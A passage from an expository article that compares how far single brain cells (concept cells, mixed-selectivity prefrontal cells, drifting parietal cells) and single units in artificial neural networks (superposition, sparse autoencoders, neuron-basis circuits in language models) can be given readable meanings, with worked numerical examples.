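Some neurons hardly use spikes. Most cells in the retina, apart from those whose axons form the optic nerve, signal with a voltage that rises and falls smoothly, and they release more or less neurotransmitter as it changes. These cells don't even look binary, but that doesn't make them harder to explain, because their output resembles the activation of an artificial unit.

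Chemical modulation is a bigger problem. Substances such as dopamine and serotonin can spread beyond a single synapse and change how readily many cells fire, or how strongly they respond to particular inputs. A description of a brain cell may therefore be accurate while an animal is alert and wrong when it is drowsy, so researchers have to find out which conditions the description applies to. By contrast, an artificial unit's weights and bias normally stay fixed after training.

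### When a firing rate is enough

Whether a firing rate is an adequate summary depends on what receives the spikes. If the receiver responds slowly and adds up many inputs, it averages out the exact times, so an explanation can use the rate. If it responds differently to two spikes 10 milliseconds apart than to two spikes 12 milliseconds apart, as the finch's muscle does, the explanation has to include the timing.

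A researcher can test whether spike timing matters by shifting the spikes slightly while keeping their number the same. *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* reports such a test on a model network that infers what caused its input. Adding a little noise moved the spike times noticeably but left the inferences almost as accurate as before. Even with 30 times as much noise, the errors grew only modestly. A firing rate would therefore summarize the cells in this network well, but not the finch's motor units, where the same kind of change alters the bird's breathing.

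A change in firing rate can also be detected quickly if many cells are read together. Suppose 1,000 similar cells each fire five times a second. Together they produce about 25 spikes every 5 milliseconds. If they all double their rate, the count rises to about 50, an increase well beyond the chance variation of about 5. A receiver connected to all 1,000 could detect the change within 5 milliseconds, while a single cell would usually not have fired in that time. This works only if the cells vary roughly independently, because adding them together doesn't remove noise they share.

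The properties of individual cells affect how well a group of them can follow a changing input. *Encoding performance of cortical neurons critically depends on their morphological and neurophysiological properties* (Revah, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a population's accuracy depends on the number of cells, their size, and how long their background noise lasts, and confirms these predictions in experiments. Shapira and colleagues report that human cells from layers 2 and 3 can follow inputs that fluctuate up to 400 to 600 times a second, compared with 100 to 200 for similar cells in rats. They attribute this partly to the human cells' larger dendrites, which make the voltage rise more steeply at the start of a spike. A researcher studying such tissue may be able to ignore which cell fired when, but still need to measure the whole group's firing rate every few milliseconds.

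A firing rate also describes only a cell's output. To explain that rate, a researcher still has to describe what happens in the cell's dendrites. Poirazi and Mel's result suggests that a small two-layer network can be enough when only the average rate matters. Predicting individual spikes requires a description with a memory and perhaps several thousand numbers. Either description is manageable for one cell, but researchers have to estimate the numbers from experiments, and may have to do so again for a neighbouring cell.

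## Whether single brain cells have readable meanings

Researchers can describe in detail how a cell turns its inputs into spikes without knowing what the spikes stand for. Barlow held that a high-level cell stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. The most direct test comes from people with severe epilepsy, whose doctors sometimes implant electrodes in the brain for a week or so to find out where the seizures begin. Some of these electrodes end in wires fine enough to pick up single cells, so researchers can record how those cells respond when the patients look at pictures.

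### Cells that respond to one person

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight of these patients. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and that people need to form new memories. In the morning, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, animals, buildings and objects. The researchers quickly checked which pictures any cell had responded to, then showed three to eight different views of each person or thing in those pictures. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each time.

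The researchers recorded 993 units, each either one cell or a few cells whose spikes the wire could not separate. A unit counted as responding only if its firing exceeded its usual level by five standard deviations. By this standard, 132 units responded, on average to only about 3% of the pictures. Fifty-one of the 132 responded to different views of the same person, building, animal or object.

One cell in the hippocampus fired about five spikes for photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and almost none for anything else. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, to Berry in her Catwoman costume, and to the written words "Halle Berry". It did not respond to pictures of other people as Catwoman. A third unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient thought both buildings were the Opera House,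 so the unit's response matched what the patient believed the picture showed.

In UCLA's *Single Cell Recognition Research Finds a Halle Berry Neuron* (2005), Christof Koch, one of the researchers, contrasted cells like the Halle Berry neuron with the conventional picture of neurons as "simple switches or relays". The contrast is a bit too strong, because a cell could be a simple switch and still respond only to Halle Berry if the cells that send it signals had already done the processing needed to recognise her.

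### Why ninety pictures are too few

A cell that responds only to Aniston in a set of 87 pictures may still respond to many things outside the set. Suppose a patient knows 20,000 people, places and things, and a cell responds to 200 of them, including Aniston. If researchers showed the patient Aniston and 80 things drawn at random from everything the patient knows, the cell would respond to none of the 80 about 45% of the time (0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45), and the researchers would miss the other 199 things it responds to. The real test was weaker than this, because most of the pictures were repeated views of about 14 people or things.

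The number of responsive cells also suggests that each cell responds to several things. If every cell responded to just one thing in 20,000, the 94 pictures in the morning session would include the right one for about one cell in 200. The researchers recorded 47 units in a typical session, so they would have found a responsive one in every four or five sessions. They found about six per session. Some of this gap may arise because they chose pictures the patients knew well, and cells may be more likely to respond to familiar things. Quian Quiroga and colleagues likewise reasoned that because they found Aniston's picture so quickly, the cell probably represents more than Aniston.

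Later tests support this. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a cell that fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, but also, more weakly, for Whoopi Goldberg. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, explain such cases by association. If you meet two people at the same event, a cell that fired for only one of them may start firing for the other. A label like "Aniston and people this patient connects with her" is still readable, but a researcher would need to know the patient's history to guess it.

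*Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes an assembly of cells for each concept, so no concept depends on a single cell. In this account, a face and a name activate different cells in the assembly, which then activate the rest.

### Concepts or visual features

Newer, larger recordings confirm that such cells exist. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) showed 17 patients 100 to 150 pictures each, then made each patient a short illustrated story from at most 12 pictures that had triggered responses. Of 1,415 units, 314 responded to exactly one of these pictures, and 86 of the 314 also responded to the written name of what it showed. Niediek and colleagues call only these 86 "concept cells". The responses were still present the next morning. In the hippocampus and amygdala, the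 cells also fired more while patients recalled the relevant part of the story, before its picture reappeared.

A neuron's label would be less useful if it held only during one task. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, tested this by asking 16 patients to compare pictures in five ways. Patients saw a question, such as "Bigger?" or "Like better?", and then two pictures from a set of four. Of 3,109 neurons, 597 distinguished between the pictures, and for 524 of those the question made no significant overall difference, so most labels in this region held when the task changed. One cell, for example, fired for a biscuit whatever the patient had to decide about it. Another 127 neurons responded to the question but not to which picture was shown, and only 50 responded to particular combinations of the two.

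Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, question what a cell's label refers to. According to WashU's *Researchers identify brain cells key to facial recognition*, they showed celebrity faces to 12 patients and recorded 2,048 neurons. In a space where similar-looking faces lie close together, a cell might respond to every face in one region. It would then seem to stand for a person but respond just as well to a lookalike. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala* extends this account to objects in general, with recordings from 3,173 neurons, and reports that it also held for new pictures.

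Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that a study of this kind showed each picture only once and set the threshold for a response at two standard deviations instead of five. If firing followed a bell curve, a cell that responded to nothing would pass that threshold for about 2% of pictures, or roughly ten in a set of 500. They add that the cells responded after more than 400 milliseconds, which is late for visual processing and fits memory better. Their own example is a cell that fired for Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who look nothing alike but both played opponents in *Rocky* films.

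Visual resemblance can't explain why a cell responds to a written name or fires during recall, when no picture is on the screen. This is good evidence that the 86 cells in Niediek's study stand for concepts. But the other 228 selective units did not respond to the name, and many could be tuned to visual features. *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features*, which used sets of 500 pictures, also reports cells whose firing reflected how memorable a picture was, which researchers would miss if they looked only for the people and things in the pictures.

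### Sparse coding and the cost of spikes

Cells in the medial temporal lobe stay silent for most pictures. Neuroscientists call a code sparse when only a few of its cells are active at once, and there are general reasons to expect such codes in brains. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field showed that sparseness can also lead to cells with recognisable meanings.

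They treated a small patch of a photograph, I, as a sum of patterns φᵢ, each multiplied by the activity aᵢ of one unit. A program then looked for patterns and activities that made this total as small as possible:

E = Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first part adds up, pixel by pixel, the squared error between the patch and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty on activity, where λ sets the penalty's weight and σ is a scaling constant. Olshausen and Field tried several forms of S, including the plain size of the activity, |x|. With that choice and σ = 1, a single unit with activity 2 adds a penalty of 2λ. Two units with activity 1.41 each have the same total squared activity but add a penalty of 2.83λ, so the program uses one unit when one is enough.

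They trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes. For each patch, the program found the activities that gave the lowest total, and after every hundred patches it adjusted the patterns to reduce the error further. After about 400,000 patches, most of the patterns had become short stripes or edges, each with its own position, angle and width. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to much the same things, although the program used no brain recordings. An older method, which looks for uncorrelated patterns that capture the most variation, had mostly produced patterns that spread over the whole patch and did not resemble what any known cell responds to.

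In another test, Olshausen and Field built artificial images from known parts, such as single bright pixels or gratings, and the program recovered those parts. So if the world is made of recurring parts, a sparse code can give each one its own unit. They acknowledged that their method didn't account for cells that prefer one direction of movement, or for the more complicated responses at later stages of vision. It is also unclear whether real synapses could learn this way, since each synapse may need information about many distant cells.

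The energy argument starts from the cost of a spike. After each one, a cell has to pump ions back across its membrane. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated in 2003 that the human cortex can afford to have perhaps 1% of its cells strongly active at once. Under such a limit, what matters is how much information each active cell contributes. For 100 cells that are either on or off, the numbers are:

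| Cells active at once | Possible patterns | Bits in total | Bits per active cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 75 million | 26.2 | 5.2 |
| 50 | 10²⁹ | 96.3 | 1.9 |

The brain conveys more information per unit of energy when fewer cells are active at once. But if only one cell were active at a time, 100 cells could send only 100 different messages, so energy efficiency is an argument for small groups of active cells rather than grandmother cells.

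The cells in a small group don't necessarily have readable meanings. For example, a cell that fired for 200 unrelated things out of 20,000 would be silent 99% of the time if all 20,000 came up equally often. It would use little energy, but it would be very hard to label.

### Cells that mix several variables

Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues argued in 2013 that some brain regions benefit from cells without simple meanings. They analysed recordings of 237 cells in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps animals follow rules and plan. The recordings came from two monkeys that saw two objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember both in order. In some blocks of trials, the monkey then saw a second sequence and let go of a bar if it matched the first. In other blocks, it saw three objects and had to look at the two it remembered,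 in the right order. Four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks made 24 conditions.

Many of the cells responded to combinations of object, order and task, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. One fired when object C came first, and more strongly in the matching task. Another fired mostly for object A or D in second place, but only in the recall task and only after C. A label could describe what the second cell responds to, but there is no existing word for it.

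Miller and Fusi (2013) explain the benefit with a version of exclusive-or. In their example, a monkey learns that a picture of a dog goes with a bone and a picture of a boat goes with a sail. A receiving cell should fire when the second picture belongs with the first. It gets input from two specialised cells, whose outputs are x and y. The value of x is 1 if the first picture was the boat and 0 if it was the dog. The value of y is 1 if the second picture was the sail and 0 if it was the bone.

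The receiving cell has to fire when x and y are equal and stay silent when they differ. This is exclusive-or with the answers reversed, so a cell that only compares a weighted sum of x and y with a threshold can't do it. Now add a mixed cell, z, that fires only when the dog comes first and the bone second, and let the receiving cell fire when x + y + 2z − 1.5 is above zero:

| First picture | Second picture | x | y | z | Sum | Receiving cell |
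|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | bone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | fires |
| dog | sail | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | silent |
| boat | bone | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | silent |
| boat | sail | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | fires |

There are 16 ways to divide four conditions into "fire" and "stay silent". The two specialised cells allow 14 of them, and adding the mixed cell allows all 16. The advantage grows quickly with the number of conditions. The monkeys' 24 conditions can be divided in 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, ways. Rigotti and colleagues estimated that a large enough group of cells like the ones they recorded would let a receiving cell make essentially all of these divisions. Simulated cells that each responded to only one variable allowed fewer than 256.

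The mixing may also matter for behaviour. When the monkeys made mistakes in the recall task, the number of possible divisions fell sharply, although the researchers could still tell from the cells' activity which objects the monkeys had seen. Rigotti and colleagues didn't test whether less mixing causes mistakes.

A mixed cell can still have a readable meaning, such as "dog, then bone", and 24 cells that each responded to one condition would also allow every division. Rigotti and colleagues checked for this arrangement, but found that most cells responded to many conditions in varying degrees. They also note that physiologists often find the specialised cells they look for but are puzzled by many of the others. A literature made up largely of the clearest cases would make brains look easier to read than they are.

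Researchers have not settled how common the mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* found only a limited amount of it in either region. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports that some cells in monkey prefrontal cortex responded only to a number or only to a decision, while others mixed the two. Training may also affect the mixing. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, two monkeys learned an exclusive-or rule about colours and shapes, and the activity of their prefrontal cells varied along fewer dimensions as they learned.

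### Cells whose responses drift

A cell's label is also less useful if it stops being accurate over time. In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) trained five mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze. White or black walls at the start indicated which way to turn at the end, and the walls in between were identical, so the mouse had to remember the cue. The mice performed almost perfectly for weeks while the researchers imaged the same cells in the posterior parietal cortex, which helps turn what an animal sees into what it does.

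On any one day, about 29% of the active cells fired differently on white and black trials, but the group of cells that did so changed within weeks. Among those the researchers could follow for at least 15 days, only about 7% kept a consistent relationship to the task over intervals of 10 to 20 days. In separate mice, silencing cells around this area cut performance from about 85% correct to little better than chance, so these changes were probably happening in cells the animals needed for the task.

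Driscoll and colleagues found that cells often gained or lost a preference but rarely swapped one for its opposite, which may explain how the mice keep performing while the cells change. Suppose a receiving cell adds up ten cells that fire more on black trials, and three of them lose the preference. The sum is still higher on black trials, but by less. A computer program trained to read one day's activity stayed above chance for over a week, but it gradually got worse. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* describes another possibility from earlier theory, in which the changes cancel out. If one cell fires two more spikes and another fires two fewer, a receiver that weights them equally gets the same total.

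Some apparent drift could be measurement error, since researchers must match cells between images taken on different days, and a wrong match looks like a cell that has changed. Driscoll and colleagues checked every match by eye and left out days when they weren't sure. They also found small but significant changes between the first and second half of a single session, when mismatches are much less of a concern.

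Changes in behaviour are harder to rule out as a cause of apparent drift. Suppose a cell responds to stripes only when a mouse is alert. If the mouse is alert on Monday and drowsy on Friday, the cell will seem to have lost its response to stripes. Sadeh and Clopath (2022), in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, point to arousal as a possible cause. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026) points to changes in how an animal samples what is in front of it. Driscoll and colleagues accounted for the mouse's running, position and rewards and still found drift, but their model did not include every aspect of the mouse's state.

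A cell that responds to stripes when the mouse is alert can keep its label once researchers add alertness to it, but a cell whose response has drifted needs a new one. The evidence so far suggests a mixture of the two, and nobody has established how much each contributes.

Driscoll and colleagues suspected that drift might occur only in regions that need flexibility, because earlier studies had found more stable responses in areas closer to the senses and the muscles. This now seems less likely, because Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) found drift in visual, touch and motor areas too. Their study, *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, followed more than 110,000 neurons over 47 days as mice ran through a maze.

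Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, found that drift in the parietal and visual cortex doesn't fit the simplest model, in which cells change by many small random steps. If a few cells change abruptly while the rest stay the same, the changed cells are easier for a receiver to detect and ignore. Researchers who label cells could likewise recheck only the ones that no longer agree with the others.

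### Where single-cell labels work

Labels for single cells work fairly well at the start of the cortex's visual pathway, where "an edge at this angle, in this place" describes many cells, but less well further along. Rey, Gori and colleagues contrast the selective cells of the medial temporal lobe with cells in the visual areas that feed it, which respond in varying degrees to many pictures (*Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, 2020). A researcher has to compare several of these visual cells to tell what the animal is looking at. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues found that certain combinations of cells in visual recordings were easier to interpret than single cells (*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, 2023).

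The best evidence that single brain cells can be labelled with a meaning comes from the human medial temporal lobe, though the evidence is stronger in some regions than in others. In Niediek's study, among units that responded to exactly one picture, 43% in the amygdala also responded to the written name of what it showed, compared with 32% in the hippocampus and 12% in the neighbouring parahippocampal cortex, where many cells respond to scenes.

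A label for a prefrontal cell often has to include the situation. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* reports human prefrontal cells that respond to particular word meanings, but the responses depend on the sentence, so knowing which word a person heard isn't enough to predict them. In the mouse's parietal cortex, most labels last for days or weeks at best. Labels for human concept cells may last longer, but the patients in the 2005 study had their electrodes for only 7 to 10 days, too short a time to detect the month-long changes that Driscoll and colleagues saw in mice.

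## Whether single units in artificial networks have readable meanings

Labels for artificial units don't drift, because the weights normally stay fixed after training. Researchers can also test each unit on millions of inputs instead of about ninety pictures. Still, most researchers came to believe that few units had a meaning worth writing down, and many trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find meanings spread across several units. In 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on single units too early.

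### The cat-and-car unit

Some units respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic. The best-known example is unit 4e:55 of the image classifier InceptionV1, which responds strongly to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. If 4e:55 is active, the picture might contain a cat, a car, or something else that nobody has yet found to activate it. Language models seem to have similar units. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) describes one in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

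In 2020 Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues at OpenAI described a circuit that seemed to explain why some units respond to unrelated things. InceptionV1 has a unit that detects cars, and its output appeared to spread over several dog units in the next layer. They suggested that this could work because dogs and cars seldom appear in the same place, and that it left more units free for other things. They called the effect superposition, and Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic developed the idea in 2022.

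### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer has two units, whose outputs can be positive or negative, but has to store three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature its own direction in the plane formed by the two outputs, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Feature B, for example, lowers unit 1 by 0.5 and raises unit 2 by 0.87. The next layer recovers B by multiplying unit 1's output by −0.5 and unit 2's by 0.87, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero. It recovers A and C the same way, using their own numbers.

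| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | A as read | B as read | C as read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The layer stores a feature perfectly when it occurs alone. When two occur together, each comes out at half strength, and three cancel completely, so the arrangement is useful only if the features rarely occur together. If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, an active feature overlaps with at least one other about 2% of the time, compared with 75% if each is present half the time. Larger layers can gain much more from this arrangement, because a space with many dimensions contains a vast number of directions that interfere with one another only slightly.

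Both units in the example are polysemantic, but polysemantic units don't prove that a network uses superposition. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways they can arise. The simplest is a rotation, such as the pair of units that represent a + b and a − b. Each unit responds to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other.

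### Sparse autoencoders

If networks do use superposition, a researcher has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder takes the outputs of a layer, x, and rewrites them as a sum of directions dᵢ, each multiplied by a strength fᵢ that can't be negative. Apart from a constant offset, training makes this total as small as possible:

L = |x − Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Olshausen and Field minimised nearly the same total, a squared error plus a penalty on activity. They searched for the best strengths for each patch of a photograph, whereas an autoencoder calculates the strengths in one step with one of its layers.

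Suppose the two units above output (1, 0). An autoencoder that had learned the directions A, B and C could reproduce this with A at strength 1, or with A at 1.5 and B and C at 0.5 each, because equal amounts of all three cancel. The strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, so the penalty is smaller for A alone. The penalty also distorts the result slightly. With λ = 0.1, the total of error and penalty is lowest when A is at 0.95 rather than 1.

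In a 2023 study, Anthropic trained an autoencoder on the 512 units of a one-layer language model and obtained about 4,000 features. A person rated units and features, on a scale up to 14, on how clearly and consistently they could be described. The median feature scored 12, while the median unit scored 0, which means the rater could not form any hypothesis about the unit.

In another 2023 project, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe each unit in the older model GPT-2 and then predict the unit's activations from the description alone. Cammarata, who started the project, reports that about 1.7% of units were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. With so few interpretable units, it made sense to study features instead.

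But a clear label on a feature is weaker evidence than it looks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) reviews reports that sparse autoencoders and several other methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so the explanation must come from the input or the method. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. Anyone who labels a feature or unit should check what the same procedure finds in an untrained network.

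### Circuits built from single units

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether single units are worse than autoencoder features for explaining what a model does. The main task was subject-verb agreement. A model should prefer "does" to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like", even though the nearest noun is plural, and "do" after "The athletes that the managers like".

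They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about 459,000 units of the kind they studied. From 300 pairs of sentences, they estimated how much each unit contributed to the preference for the right verb. They kept the units with the largest contributions, set all the others to their average output, and tried the result on 40 new pairs. They then scored the selected units, which they call a circuit, on faithfulness:

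faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with no units) ÷ (preference of the whole model − preference with no units)

"No units" means that every unit outputs its average. Suppose the whole model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one, the circuit alone scores it 3.8 points above, and the gap is 0 with no units. The circuit's faithfulness is then 0.95. Arora and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which they set the circuit's units to their averages and left the others running. If the circuit is complete, the gap should disappear.

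About 200 units, counting a unit once for each word where it mattered, were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, which is about as compact as a circuit of autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues attribute the earlier preference for features partly to comparisons that used a layer's output after the model had mixed the contributions of all its units. Circuits built from that output needed about 100 times as many parts. A better way of estimating each unit's contribution closed the rest of the gap. Single units are also more accurate, because an autoencoder never reconstructs a layer perfectly, and the leftover error, which no one can interpret, can affect the answer.

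In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Arora and colleagues found small sets of units for the intermediate step of identifying the state, and could change the model's answer by changing those units' activations.

The agreement test selects units by their effect, so it doesn't show that anyone can say what all 200 do. Choosing between two verb forms is also a small part of what a language model does. Still, the result removes one of the main reasons for preferring features over single units, which was that a behaviour seemed to involve too many units to study.

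### A second look at the classic examples

Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for the famous examples, including the one he had helped to publish. In the new reading, described by Gao Yunyi (2026) in an article for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, the cat-and-car unit detects V shapes. It responds to the fronts of cars, flames, the pointed faces of foxes and the spreading jets of water from a fireboat, while round objects such as balls and wheels push its output in the opposite direction.

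On this account, the older method went wrong because it optimised an image to excite the unit as much as possible. InceptionV1's training images included many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in the optimised images and researchers took the unit for an animal detector. Cammarata's group kept the optimisation close to the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked at what suppresses a unit as well as what excites it.

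The dog units that seemed to store a car turned out to detect anything symmetrical that faces the camera, including a car seen from the front. Their output goes to units that identify cars as well as units that identify dogs. Cammarata found nothing later in the network that decodes the combination as a hidden car, and says he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

"V shape" is a good label if it predicts how the unit responds to new pictures. The unit's responses to foxes and flames support the label, because nobody would have expected a unit that detects cats and cars to respond to a fireboat. However, a loose enough label can fit almost any set of pictures after the fact.

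Gao reports that Cammarata also tried to force superposition to appear by cutting one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 units to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. Under the superposition hypothesis, one would expect units in such a small layer to combine unrelated features. Instead, all ten units were readable, and each detected a more general feature. One curve unit, for example, replaced ten units that had each detected curves at a different angle. This is good evidence that networks can save space by representing features more coarsely. It may be an easy case, though, because superposition works best for rare features, and curves and circles appear in most photographs.

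### Units that grow offshoots

Cammarata's alternative explanation for polysemantic units is "recursive generalization". As a network trains, a unit that detects one thing starts to respond to something related, and then to something related to that. One unit in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Gao gives a longer chain from an image model, in which a unit for yellow rapeseed flowers starts responding to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

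The unit would seem polysemantic to someone who saw only its responses to the flowers and the broccoli, though someone who had watched those responses develop could explain every step. Knowing the steps makes the mixture less arbitrary but not necessarily short to describe, since a long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things. The same difficulty applies to the brain cell that fired for both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow.

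### Poles, and the 90% estimate

Cammarata's main figures for language models count "poles" instead of units. The units in most recent language models are slightly more elaborate than the one described at the start. Each computes two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and multiplies them after passing g through a function called SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero:

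y = SiLU(g) × u

The sum g works like a gate. If g is 3, SiLU gives about 2.86, so the output is 5.7 when u is 2 and −5.7 when u is −2. If g is −3, the gate is nearly closed, and the output is only −0.28 when u is 2. The unit multiplies its output by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to a running total, called the residual stream, that later layers use as input. A negative output adds the same list with its signs reversed. The positive and negative outputs can therefore have different functions, and Cammarata calls each a pole.

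In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates the following:

| Jobs of the pole | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3, but warns that the figures depend on where researchers set several thresholds, and most of all on how they treat weak activations. One unit responds strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Whether a researcher counts one job or three for this unit depends on how many of the weaker activations they include.

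Counting poles also gives a higher figure than counting units would. A unit that detects one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two poles with one main job each. If each pole had a 90% chance of having one main job, independently of the other, only 81% of units would be readable at both poles.

The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different tests, so the rise between them does not measure three years of progress. The OpenAI project tested whether a written description could predict a unit's activations, while the audit sorts poles by how many functions they seem to have. A unit could easily pass the audit and fail the older test. The models also differ, and Cammarata thinks newer designs are inherently more readable.

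### Testing descriptions and removing weak activations

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests descriptions more strictly. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, the units of each layer form separate groups, called experts, and a small component, the router, sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of them.

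In each layer, the model sends each token to selected experts, which together have 4,096 units. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations, about 7.8%, and set the rest to zero. They didn't change one further expert, which handles every token. The model's loss, which measures its prediction error, rose by 2.9%. If the loss rose from 2.00 to 2.06, for example, the model would typically give the correct next token a probability of 12.8% instead of 13.5%.

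Strong activations are easier to describe than weak ones. If the weak ones contribute little, researchers can leave most of the *Titanic* unit's weaker associations out of its label without losing much.

Tigges and colleagues then grouped each unit's strong activations into "modes", based on what caused the activations and how later units used them. Most units had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, a unit for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

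AI agents ran experiments on the units and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** A separate model read the description and a passage of text, and judged whether the unit would fire. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** Switching a unit off makes the model's predictions worse. When the researchers replaced the unit with activations predicted from its description, they recovered 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
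- **Writing.** From the description, a model wrote text that made units fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is lenient because telling a passage about Colorado from random text is much easier than predicting whether a Colorado unit will fire for Utah. The writing test is more convincing because the description has to work on text that was not used to produce it. The simulation test comes closest to the definition of interpretability used here. In that test, the descriptions leave about a quarter of the repairable damage unexplained even at high activations, where they work best.

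Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what units contribute to the answer as well as what makes them fire. One unit in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to produce the name "John". The unit looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs alone, and an automatic description based on when it fires didn't mention its effect on the output. In the cases they sampled, they found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

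### More units in larger models

Tigges and colleagues took their 7.8% from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. The test allowed each model's loss to rise by at most 2.9% and measured how many units the model had to keep for each token.

Seventeen of the models were dense, which means that every token passes through every unit. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their units. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of units in the model grew much faster, from about 37,000 to 1.3 million, so the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold:

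| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Units needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Reading 286,000 labels at one per second would take more than three days and explain only one token. The problem also gets worse as models become more capable, and the most capable models are the ones people most want to understand.

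These numbers don't contradict the circuit of 200 units that Arora and colleagues found. Their test covered only how a model chooses between two forms of a verb, while this one requires the model to keep almost all of its ability to predict text. A researcher may need to read only a few hundred labels to answer a narrow question, but a complete account requires reading a very large and growing number of them.

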